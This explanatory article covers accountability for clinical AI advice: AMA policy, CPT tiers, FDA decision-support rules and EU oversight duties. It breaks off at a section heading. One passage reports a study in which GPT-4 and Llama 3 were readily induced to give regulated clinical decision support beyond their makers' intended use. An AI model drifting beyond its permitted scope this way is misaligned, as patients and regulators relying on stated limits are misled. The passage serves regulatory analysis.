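# Who is accountable when AI advises a clinician: augmented intelligence, liability and oversight

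## What does "augmented intelligence" mean in medicine?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of physicians in the United States, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" for artificial intelligence in health care. The term describes a division of labour in which software finds a pattern, calculates a risk or suggests a diagnosis, and a clinician decides what to do about it. Companies sell much of today's medical AI for use in this way.

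If an AI model's advice is wrong and a patient is harmed, the clinician is the obvious person to blame because they made the decision. However, the company that built the model (the developer) or the hospital, clinic or health system that chose to use it (the deploying organisation) may have been better placed to notice the fault. Who is accountable depends partly on the law and partly on the facts, including whether the clinician checked the advice carefully or accepted it with a single click.

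The AMA (2024) defines augmented intelligence as "evidence-based, computational methods and systems that enhance human capabilities and decision-making". It uses a separate term, automated decision-making, for data and algorithms that produce a decision without human intervention.

### What an advising model does

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. It comes in very different forms.

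In image flagging, for example, software examines a mammogram and draws a box around an area that resembles the cancers in its training images, but it does not write a report. The radiologist looks at the box and the rest of the image, then decides whether the patient needs a biopsy.

Some AI tools advise clinicians by giving them a risk score. *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (Madara, 2018), a letter from the AMA's then chief executive, enclosed a board report with an early example from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. One model used insurance claims to estimate, before a patient arrived, how likely that patient was to be readmitted after going home. A second model used laboratory and clinical measurements to revise the estimate every 15 minutes during the stay. If the two estimates disagreed before discharge, rules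 also produced by machine learning determined which one took precedence, although the clinician still made the discharge decision.

A physician can type a patient's age, symptoms and test results into a language model, which writes back a likely diagnosis with reasons. The text reads fluently whether or not it is right. AMA staff warned in *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, a November 2024 policy report, that such models can fabricate content and can answer the same facts differently from one day to the next.

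When an AI only draws a box on an image, the radiologist still does nearly all of the reasoning, but when it proposes a diagnosis, most of the reasoning is already done and the physician only has to check it.

### How many physicians use AI, and for what

The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026 (The ASCO Post, 2026). The AMA (2026) reported that 81 per cent of them use AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023, and the average number of uses per physician rose from 1.1 to 2.3. Participation was voluntary, so physicians interested in AI may be over-represented.

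Much of the AI use behind that 81 per cent is paperwork. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reported that 30 per cent use AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28 per cent to document visits and billing codes, 28 per cent to summarise charts, 19 per cent to draft replies to patients' messages and 18 per cent to translate. Only 17 per cent use it for what the AMA calls assistive diagnosis. The most common use, at 39 per cent, is summarising medical research and standards of care. This use is hard to classify, because a summary that a physician reads out of curiosity is not advice about any patient, but the same summary may decide the treatment if a patient is waiting.

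O'Reilly also cited an estimate by OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool answers physicians' questions from the medical literature, that 40 per cent of US doctors use its product every day. That is hard to reconcile with a survey in which 39 per cent use any AI for research summaries at all. Either the company's estimate is high or physicians classify their use of the tool as something other than research summaries.

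More than three-quarters of respondents believed that AI improves their ability to care for patients, and 88 per cent had at least some concern about losing skills because of it. When the AMA asked which regulatory actions would do most to build their trust, respondents ranked clear rules on liability first.

### Where the word came from

The idea is older than medical AI. The engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed using computers to help people with problems too complex to handle unaided. IBM revived the word in 2016, when it told the White House that "augmented intelligence" guided its work and that it aimed to enhance human expertise, not to replicate all of human intelligence. Two years later, the AMA's board quoted that passage as the view of "a technology company" and identified IBM only in the references.

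The AMA announced its first policy on AI in June 2018. Its House of Delegates, where every state medical association and major specialty society has seats, adopted a short list of aims: to involve physicians in designing AI tools, to promote transparent and clinically validated ones, and to "explore" questions such as liability. In the accompanying report, which Madara enclosed with his letter, the board called "augmented intelligence" the more appropriate term in health care, "reflecting the enhanced capabilities of human clinical decision making" when clinicians work with AI.

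The board based its supporting argument on the limits of software at the time. A bill then before Congress distinguished general AI, at least as capable as a human across the whole range of thought, from narrow AI, which handles specific applications such as image recognition or translation. Three experts had told a House subcommittee that general AI was decades away. The board reasoned that medical AI was therefore narrow and could only augment human intelligence. That argument is weaker now that one language model can work through cases from any specialty. By 2024 the AMA gave a different reason, which does not depend on the state of the technology. It prefers the word "augmented" to reflect "its perspective" that these tools "support rather than explicitly replace human decision-making".

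In 2019, AMA delegates resolved that AI should enhance human intelligence and the patient-physician relationship "rather than replace it". The same policy, set out in the AMA's *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019), put liability on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and to avert harm. Although the AMA had chosen the word "augmented" within the previous year to describe software that supports a clinician, the policy also covered autonomous systems. It required developers of such systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment to accept liability for system failure and misdiagnosis, and to carry insurance for it.

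In November 2023 the AMA's board approved principles on oversight, disclosure, liability, privacy and insurers' use of AI, but turning them into policy took another year. MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns* reported that delegates at the June 2024 meeting debated a report and two resolutions, one of them to make "augmented intelligence" the preferred term, and postponed the decisions until November. The resulting policy, reprinted in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), contains the AMA's most exact account of who should make decisions. It defines a "qualified human" as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. "With few exceptions", which the policy does not list, such a person should be able to intervene or override the model.

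In June 2025, American Medical Association (AMA) delegates called for clinical AI tools to come with explanations that a physician can interpret and act on. The AMA reported that they wanted an independent third party, not the developer, to judge whether a tool meets that standard. They added that an explanation is no substitute for clinical trials.

At the June 2026 meeting, delegates again endorsed AI as an assistive tool and, in the AMA's words, "not an autonomous decision-maker". *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) lists the conditions they want in law for tools that are autonomous or partly so: the tools must work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician", have auditable data on safety and efficacy, and be subject to rules on liability and documentation. The American College of Physicians, which represents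 specialists in internal medicine, used "augmented" in the same sense as the AMA in a position paper described in Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026).

### Three tiers in the billing codes

The AMA also maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that US physicians use to bill for their services, and there it needed finer distinctions than one word could supply. An appendix to the codes sorts AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. An editorial panel revised the definitions in May 2026, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* has the current ones:

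| Tier | What the software produces | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, with no score, classification or conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as an index or a risk score, with no conclusion | Uses the measure in managing the patient |
| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or a specific course of action | Accepts or rejects it |
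| Autonomous, Level II | A management step that will go ahead after, for example, an alert | Has a reasonable chance to stop it first |
| Autonomous, Level III | A management step that starts automatically | Reviews performance over time and intervenes if necessary |

Software that only draws the box on the mammogram is assistive. If it also prints a probability of cancer, it has produced a score and becomes augmentative. The readmission estimate also belongs in the augmentative category, whose definition names risk scores. The boundary is unclear, though. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), the version before the revision, used a risk assessment from an electrocardiogram as its example of an assistive service. Applicants for new codes had told the panel that they could not tell assistive services from augmentative ones, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep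 pace with tech*.

If the language model recommends one definitive diagnosis, which the physician then accepts or rejects, it fits the definition of autonomous software at Level I, although this is what most people mean by augmented intelligence. If the model offers several possibilities without choosing one, no tier fits well, because a list of candidate diagnoses is more than a measurement but less than a conclusion.

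The CPT sense of "autonomous" is thus wider than the usual one, in which AI reaches a clinical conclusion or takes a clinical action with no clinician reviewing that case first. Level I software is not autonomous in the usual sense, because a physician has to judge each recommendation. The appendix helps the panel word billing codes but does not settle who is liable. Of those codes, 43 now carry one of the three labels, up from one in 2021.

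The 2025 text required a physician's "interpretation and report" for augmentative software. In a change that matters for accountability, the 2026 definition drops that requirement for the augmentative tier but keeps it for the assistive tier. For augmentative software, the panel noted instead that existing codes typically capture the physician's work. A risk score can now count as augmentative when it is just one data element in an ordinary consultation.

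### A description and a norm

Someone who calls a product augmented intelligence is claiming both that a clinician reviews the software's output before anything happens to the patient and that a clinician should make the decision. The second claim can be right even if the product is used without that review.

"Augmented intelligence" is most clearly the wrong description when people spend too little time on the AI's output to review it properly. The AMA's November 2024 report cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into the insurer Cigna, whose automated tools denied 300,000 claims in two months. Each claim received an average of 1.2 seconds of human review, or about 100 hours in total. These decisions concerned payment, not treatment, but the same thing could happen in a hospital if clinicians could clear a queue of AI alerts by clicking "accept" on each one.

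Even a clinician with plenty of time is hardly reviewing an order based on an algorithm that can't be explained, because there may be nothing to check. In the report behind the 2025 policy on explanations, the AMA's science council found that when an algorithm is not explainable, the clinician's training and expertise play no part in the decision, and the clinician may feel compelled to act on information of unknown origin.

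Sometimes nobody reviews the case at all. The 2025 code book gave retinal imaging as its example of an autonomous service, in which software reaches a conclusion without a physician's concurrent involvement. *CPT code set facilitates development of useful AI-powered devices*, an AMA article by Robeznieks, nonetheless listed "autonomous" as one way of delivering care through augmented intelligence. In the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*, Richard Frank, a physician on the CPT panel, stated the norm as a prediction, saying that autonomous devices are "still going to be under the judgment of the prudent physician". That is a reasonable hope for medical practice, but it is a poor description of software that works without a physician's concurrent involvement.

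If a court or a hospital mistakes a norm for how clinicians should use AI for a description of how they do use it, it will hold a clinician responsible for a check that never took place, or that nobody could have carried out.

A clinician who does review an AI's advice can still rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice, even when it is wrong, instead of checking for oneself. Under-reliance is giving correct or informative advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. A radiologist who skips the parts of a mammogram that the software left unmarked shows automation bias, while one who dismisses every mark after a week of false alarms may be starting to under-rely on the software.

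### Four kinds of accountability

"Accountable" has several meanings here, and a single error can involve all of them. Suppose the mammogram software draws no box and the radiologist reports a clear scan, but a tumour was visible.

The patient may sue, which raises the question of legal liability, and the usual remedy is money. A claim against the radiologist would be for negligence, meaning harm caused by failing to take the care that the law requires. Courts measure that care against the standard of care, the conduct they expect of a reasonable clinician in the same circumstances. A claim against the developer might rest on product liability, a maker's responsibility for harm from a defective product. In their 2024 report, AMA staff accepted that physicians are "ultimately responsible" for selecting and using such tools appropriately, and warned that claiming not to know how a system works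 would probably weaken a defence. Physicians are now pressing to change how liability is divided. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports on an AMA framework that would split liability among physicians, developers and health systems, and *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) covers calls to shield physicians from liability.

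A state medical board can discipline a physician by restricting or revoking their licence, whether or not a patient sues. The board is concerned with the physician's conduct and fitness, not with compensating patients. Neither the developer's engineers nor the software holds a medical licence, and the AMA's position in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* is that software cannot hold one. Only clinicians therefore face this kind of accountability, however the fault arose.

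Institutional governance is the hospital's own control over what it buys and how staff use it. For the mammogram software, this includes whether the people who chose it tested it on the hospital's own patients and whether anyone counted the tumours it missed. Under AMA policy, institutions should not use systems whose risks they cannot mitigate. A hospital that finds such a risk can retrain its staff or switch the software off long before a lawsuit ends. In the 2026 survey, 85 per cent of physicians wanted to be consulted or directly involved when their organisation adopts AI.

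In the United States, government regulates medical devices, mainly through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews them and can keep a product off the market. By May 2024 the FDA had authorised 882 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology. Whether the FDA reviews software does not depend on how much of the clinician's reasoning the software performs. Software that marks up mammograms goes through FDA review, but in November 2024 American Medical Association (AMA) staff judged that ChatGPT and similar language models, which propose diagnoses when asked, fell "well outside the definition of a regulated medical device".

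## When does US law regulate advisory software as a medical device?

The FDA treats mammogram software and language models differently largely because of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the legal definition of a medical device covers any software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Cures Act took some clinical decision support out of that definition, so developers can sell this "non-device" software without asking the FDA first.

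Roughly speaking, Congress exempted augmented intelligence from regulation as a medical device. Software that advises a clinician can qualify for the exemption if its maker intends the clinician to be able to check the advice and not depend on it.

### The four criteria

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software must meet four criteria, all of which concern what its maker intends it to do:

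1. Inputs: it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints facts about a patient, or general medical knowledge such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. Recommendations: it supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
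4. Independent review: it lets that professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not "rely primarily" on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It is a guidance document and binds neither the agency nor developers.

Under the inputs criterion, software that analyses a mammogram or any other medical image is a device, even if it only measures or enhances the image. The radiologist's written report on the same scan counts as medical information, so software that analyses the report instead can be exempt.

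How the FDA classifies measurements depends largely on how often they are taken. It treats a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software can be exempt from device regulation if it interprets an inpatient's daily metabolic panel and suggests several intravenous fluids, but not if it uses a day's series of troponin tests to estimate the size of a heart attack. The Pittsburgh readmission model would be hard to classify because it revised its estimate every 15 minutes.

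Software that advises patients or caregivers fails the recommendations criterion, because the exemption covers only software for health care professionals. These include nurses, pharmacists and physical therapists as well as physicians.

Congress wrote the idea of augmentation into law through the independent-review criterion. The criterion doesn't test whether the software is accurate or how badly a wrong recommendation could hurt someone. Congress apparently reasoned that a clinician who can check the advice will catch the errors, so the FDA doesn't have to look for them beforehand. The clinician therefore takes over part of the regulator's job for exempt software. However, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can return a type of software to FDA oversight, after notice and a comment period, if the Secretary finds it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

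### How the FDA's reading changed

The FDA published a strict reading of the criteria in 2022 and a looser one on 6 January 2026. It reissued the looser version with a small correction on 29 January. Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces the 2022 text, so readers can compare the two versions closely.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
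| A single recommendation | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| A risk score for a disease | Device | The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for some scores, such as long-term cardiovascular risk |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the recommendations and independent-review criteria | Fail the independent-review criterion |
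| Causes of automation bias | Single answers and time pressure | Time pressure |
| Explaining how the software works | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

The FDA's change on single recommendations matters most for language models. In 2022 the agency held that software offering only one answer directed clinicians rather than supporting them. It now accepts that sometimes only one answer is sensible. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use.

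However, the FDA still considers this software a device and is only exercising "enforcement discretion", which means that it does not intend to apply the device rules. It could withdraw that policy without any action by Congress. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) found the changes to the recommendations criterion significant but "a bit confusing", since software that gives a specific output or directive fails the criterion under both versions.

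Time-critical software has gained little from the revised guidance. The January revision removed urgency from the recommendations criterion, and the reissue deleted two remaining references to it. But software for urgent uses still fails the independent review criterion, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to check its advice. For example, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion for the cardiovascular score when it predicts future heart trouble, but not when it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours.

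The FDA's remarks on automation bias changed more than its policy on urgency did. Both the 2022 and 2026 guidance describe two kinds of error, following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. In 2022 the agency added that a clinician is more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, and used this to justify treating single-answer software as a device. The 2026 guidance omits that warning without explanation. The only research it cites on automation bias is a 2004 aerospace conference paper on decisions under time pressure. The FDA did not publish evidence that single answers are safer than it had thought, though it may have had good reasons to relax its policy.

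### What developers have to disclose

A clinician can check the basis of a recommendation only if the developer reveals it. The FDA recommends that developers state:

- who should use the software, and for which patients;
- which patient data it needs, and of what quality;
- how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies;
- what is known and unknown about the patient in question, including any missing or corrupted data.

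Developers may take another approach if it still allows independent review. Under the 2026 version, they should also avoid overloading clinicians by putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available. This is sensible because a clinician with ten minutes for a patient will not read a long technical manual. It also gives developers more room to decide what a clinician needs to know.

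Two FDA examples show that whether software is regulated as a device can depend on what it discloses to the clinician. One product, which can be exempt, ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It gives the oncologist the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. The FDA treats the other product as a device. It ranks depression treatments in much the same way but doesn't provide the full reports or show which studies fit the patient.

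Software trained on a large dataset can still be a device if its recommendations come without enough explanation. One example is software that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the use is not urgent. It is a device because the clinician cannot tell which data it used, whether the validation cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables shaped the result.

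A separate federal rule requires similar disclosure whether or not the software is a device. The federal health-IT office, which runs the certification programme for electronic health records, adopted the rule as part of a package called HTI-1. Since January 2025, a company that supplies a predictive model with its certified records software has had to let users see how the model was built, including its training data, its validation and any checks for fairness. In December 2025 the office proposed removing these "model card" requirements in a deregulatory package called HTI-5, but they remain in force unless a final rule repeals them. Without them, a hospital would have to obtain the information through its contract with the supplier, and a small clinic might not have the bargaining power to do so.

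### A guideline matcher, a sepsis alert and a language model

One example is a program for patients with end-stage kidney disease. It takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics from the medical record, compares them with practice guidelines and lists the treatment options. It meets the inputs criterion because it analyses no image or signal. Its data are ordinary medical information, and it gives a professional a list to choose from. The physician can review the basis for the list independently, because the program names the guidelines, shows how the patient matches their conditions and reports any missing data, and there is time to read all this. The software meets all four criteria, so it is not a device.

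A sepsis alert, which can use similar data, searches a patient's record for signs of a life-threatening response to infection and sounds an alarm. It may meet the inputs and medical-information criteria if it relies on isolated laboratory results, but it fails both if it relies on hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings, because the FDA regards those as a pattern. Either way, it fails the recommendations criterion because it announces a specific condition, and the independent-review criterion because the clinician must act quickly. It is therefore a device, and enforcement discretion does not apply because that policy covers only software that meets the other criteria.

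The language model is harder to classify. Suppose a company sells it to physicians for diagnosis, and a physician types in a patient's symptoms, vital signs and test results. Typed text meets the inputs criterion. But if the physician uploads a photograph of a rash or an electrocardiogram trace and the model interprets it, the software is a device.

The model then names one diagnosis, which alone would have made it a device under the 2022 guidance. The 2026 guidance gives an example very close to this product, in which software usually offers several possible diagnoses but may give just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software as long as a professional reviews, revises and finalises the output.

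This condition is hard to apply to the errors that matter most. Suppose a patient has chest pain and the model confidently names acid reflux. If a heart attack was a realistic possibility, reflux was not the only appropriate answer, and the question was also urgent. Part of the mistake is that the model wrongly treated the alternatives as improbable. A developer cannot know before sale that this will never happen, so it has to show that the product offers a list when the case is uncertain and does not give advice in emergencies.

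The independent review requirement is another obstacle, because the model can give convincing reasons that may not reflect how it reached its answer. A product that links to the relevant guideline and shows which of the patient's findings fit it has a much better claim to meeting this requirement. The FDA also excludes from enforcement discretion any product that bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. That standard is hard to meet for a model trained on a huge collection of internet text.

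A well-sourced model for non-urgent diagnosis could therefore reach the market without FDA review, although the FDA might still regard it as a device. A model that routinely gives one unexplained answer should not reach the market without that review. A general-purpose chatbot may not need to meet the four criteria, because software isn't a device unless its maker intends it for medical use. This helps explain why AMA staff placed ChatGPT outside the definition of a device.

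### What the maker intends and what the clinician does

The exemption depends on the maker's intention, not on the clinician's behaviour. If physicians at one hospital compare the guidelines with the patient's record, while those at another accept the kidney-disease program's top option without checking, the software has the same legal status at both.

A developer needs to know before launch whether it must apply to the FDA, and it cannot control how a hospital schedules its staff. If legal status depended on actual use, the same product could become a device whenever a ward was short of physicians.

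The exemption's safety still depends on whether clinicians check the software's advice. The FDA says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to find out whether clinicians can review the advice independently. A successful test would not show that they will do so at the end of a long shift, and the exemption does not require anyone to measure whether they do. Experiments on how often clinicians accept wrong advice therefore test the law's premise that clinicians will check advice before acting on it.

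Checking the stated basis will not reveal every error, either. A physician may confirm that the guideline is genuine and recommends the treatment, yet miss that the software used an old kidney-function result from the record. The FDA's advice to identify the inputs helps, but the physician still has to compare them with the record. If that takes as long as working out the treatment unaided, there is much less reason to buy the software.

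### The argument over the exemption

Developers objected to the 2022 guidance from the start. *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, argued that part of the FDA's reading was narrower than Congress had intended. It also noted that the agency had abandoned the approach in its 2019 draft, which distinguished software that "drives" clinical management from software that merely "informs" it. In February 2023 an industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance because it differed so much from the draft that the public had commented on. According to the National Law Review, the FDA rejected the petition in January 2025, then loosened some of the same positions a year later.

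The case for loosening the rules is strongest for software that gives a single recommendation. The statute refers to "recommendations" but does not require software to offer several options. Under the FDA's 2022 reading, a developer with one good answer had an incentive to add options that no competent physician would choose, just to avoid FDA review. A padded list takes longer to read and may not make the physician's decision any safer. Looser rules also spare small companies the cost of an FDA application for software that does little more than apply a published guideline.

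Another National Law Review article reported that the FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment, although a lack of consultation had been central to the coalition's complaint. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concluded that the new version keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental. That seems right for image analysis and emergency alerts, which remain devices, but the change is larger for software that gives one diagnosis from typed symptoms.

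Critics worry most about language models, whose behaviour can depart from their makers' stated purpose. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Gary Weissman and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 3 could be induced to give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates. Both readily did so across a range of clinical scenarios. The models are now old, and the study did not measure harm to patients, but it still exposes a weakness in a test based on the maker's intention. Unlike a conventional program that lists treatments for kidney disease, a language model will attempt almost any question, including how to treat a stroke, unless its developer prevents it.

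The critics' argument supports asking any company that wants the exemption for a language model to show that the product stays within the exempt uses when physicians press it to go further. A statement of intended use is weak evidence of that. The argument does not require the FDA to review every chatbot.

### The FDA's 2026 consultation

The FDA began to consider such tests on 18 August 2026, when its device centre published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (models that produce text or other content). In its announcement, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess these devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The comment period closed on 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance and changes no rules.

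Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's paper in detail, though Innolitics sells help with FDA applications and has long lobbied for some of the paper's ideas. The FDA's paper places each software function on a grid. One axis measures how far the function directs or takes action, from giving information to acting without supervision. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the second axis and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, though both only give information.

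The grid includes the severity of harm, which the four Cures Act criteria leave out. It also gives less weight to labels. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an answer less directive, because the FDA would judge the substance of the output. The FDA would also assess conversations over several turns, since a chat that begins with general information can drift towards telling someone what to do.

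Before sale, developers would test their products somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test physicians. The tests would cover safety, clinical skill and performance across different groups of patients. Models that carry out multi-step tasks would also be tested on how they plan and use tools. False confidence would count as a safety failure, and tests of how the product communicates would cover automation bias. Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic settings, for example by running the software in a hospital while hiding its output from the staff. Not every product would need a prospective clinical trial.

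The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model at one moment and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can find faults that no earlier test would catch, but only after clinicians have started using the product on patients. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

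Many products will run on a foundation model, a general model built by another company. The paper is fairly clear that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device as deployed, and could not rely on tests of the underlying model alone. Foundation-model companies could give the FDA confidential information about their models, but would not have to. The device maker would therefore be answerable for a component that its supplier might change without warning, so the FDA asked how contracts and technical controls could deal with such updates.

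Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA did not say which generative AI functions are devices, so a language model could still fall outside the framework through the Cures Act exemption. Covington also warns that formal policy may be months or years away. After the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, key guidance took several years to appear.

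Sources disagree on whether any device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. MedTech Dive reported that none does, but Innolitics cites a language-model product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says the product converses with users but follows a fixed protocol underneath. The two accounts may differ only on whether the generative part performs the regulated function.

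The consultation drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that respondents included patients, health care providers and device companies. The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, a position few respondents would oppose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) backed the two-axis grid but insisted that it should not apply to software outside the legal definition of a device. If the FDA agrees, developers of exempt software will not have to take the new tests or get permission to sell.

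AdvaMed, the trade association for medical device makers, had already argued that the FDA's existing powers are sufficient. According to RAPS, it did so after an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its review pathways. In a February 2026 letter to the federal health-IT office, AdvaMed (2026) complained that outdated Medicare rules often keep AI software from patients. Other industry groups also favored existing controls when they replied to an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices. They wanted the agency to rely on the quality-management systems that manufacturers must already have, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

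Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these products, because they say the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is hard to reconcile with the Cures Act exemption, which is based on the assumption that a clinician with the right information can evaluate each recommendation. Both views can be true of a program that applies a published guideline, since the physician can read the guideline. For a language model, the providers' argument is also a reason to doubt that the exemption should apply.

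## What do European and British rules ask of the clinician who oversees a model?

Software sold to advise on a particular patient's diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device under European Union law, which has no exemption for advice that a clinician can check. The EU's AI Act will add duties for the developer and the deploying organisation on human oversight, which means that a person can understand, override and stop the system. The clinician's own duties come mainly from national law and professional regulators.

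### Why advice usually makes software a device

In the Snitem case in 2017, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided when software counts as a medical device. Philips sold a program that helped intensive-care doctors prescribe, and France required such software to pass a national certification. Philips and Snitem, the French trade association for device makers, argued that the program was already a medical device with an EU safety mark, so France could not add its own test. The court held that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even though it never acts on the body. Functions that only store or transmit data are not devices, even if they are part of the same product.

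The EU Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, then increased scrutiny. Its Rule 11 places software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. The software is in class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Developers of most class I devices certify their own products, but from class IIa upwards a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, must examine the evidence before sale.

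European rules differ most clearly from the US criteria on software that ranks chemotherapy drugs. In the FDA's example, such a product can be exempt if it gives the oncologist the full study reports. European guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, puts a very similar product in class IIa, with or without the reports. Rule 11 classifies software by how much harm a bad decision could do, not by whether the clinician could have spotted the mistake.

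Rule 11 is not easy to apply, though. Read literally, it would put the chemotherapy software in class III, because the wrong drug can kill. The guidance also considers how much the decision depends on the software, and so puts it in a lower class. Whether EU law applies depends, as in the US, on the maker's intended purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside it too.

### What the developer must design for

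Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. Most AI sold to advise clinicians about a patient needs one because of Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation.

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

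- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Some of these duties are easy to meet for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A radiologist can override the software by ignoring a mark, and a stop button matters little when the software only provides advice. Understanding the software's limits takes more work, because the developer would have to disclose, for example, the kinds of breast tissue in which it misses more tumours.

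The duty on automation bias is the most relevant to advisory software and also the vaguest. The developer must enable people to "remain aware" of the tendency, but a radiologist can be aware of it and still accept a wrong mark. A warning in the manual might be enough to comply. Article 14 is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, a requirement that doesn't apply to cancer diagnoses.

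### What the hospital must do

Article 26 sets out the duties of the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. For an AI device in a hospital, the main ones are these:

- Instructions: take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff use the system as the developer's instructions specify.
- Overseers: assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.
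- Data: make sure that any input data under the hospital's control are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- Monitoring: watch how the system operates, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report risks and serious incidents.
- Records: keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the hospital controls them.
- Staff: tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

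Strict enforcement of the duty on overseers would rule out some common arrangements. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to reject the software's advice has the training but arguably lacks the authority. Time could count as "support", but the Act sets no minimum, so a hospital could appoint a well-qualified radiologist and then give them too many scans to check properly.

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them, but only for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include emergency triage of patients but not reading mammograms.

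A developer or deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Each member state decides how far to fine its public bodies, which may include public hospitals. A salaried clinician is not normally the deployer, but a doctor who runs a solo practice is, and must also provide a competent overseer.

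### When the duties begin

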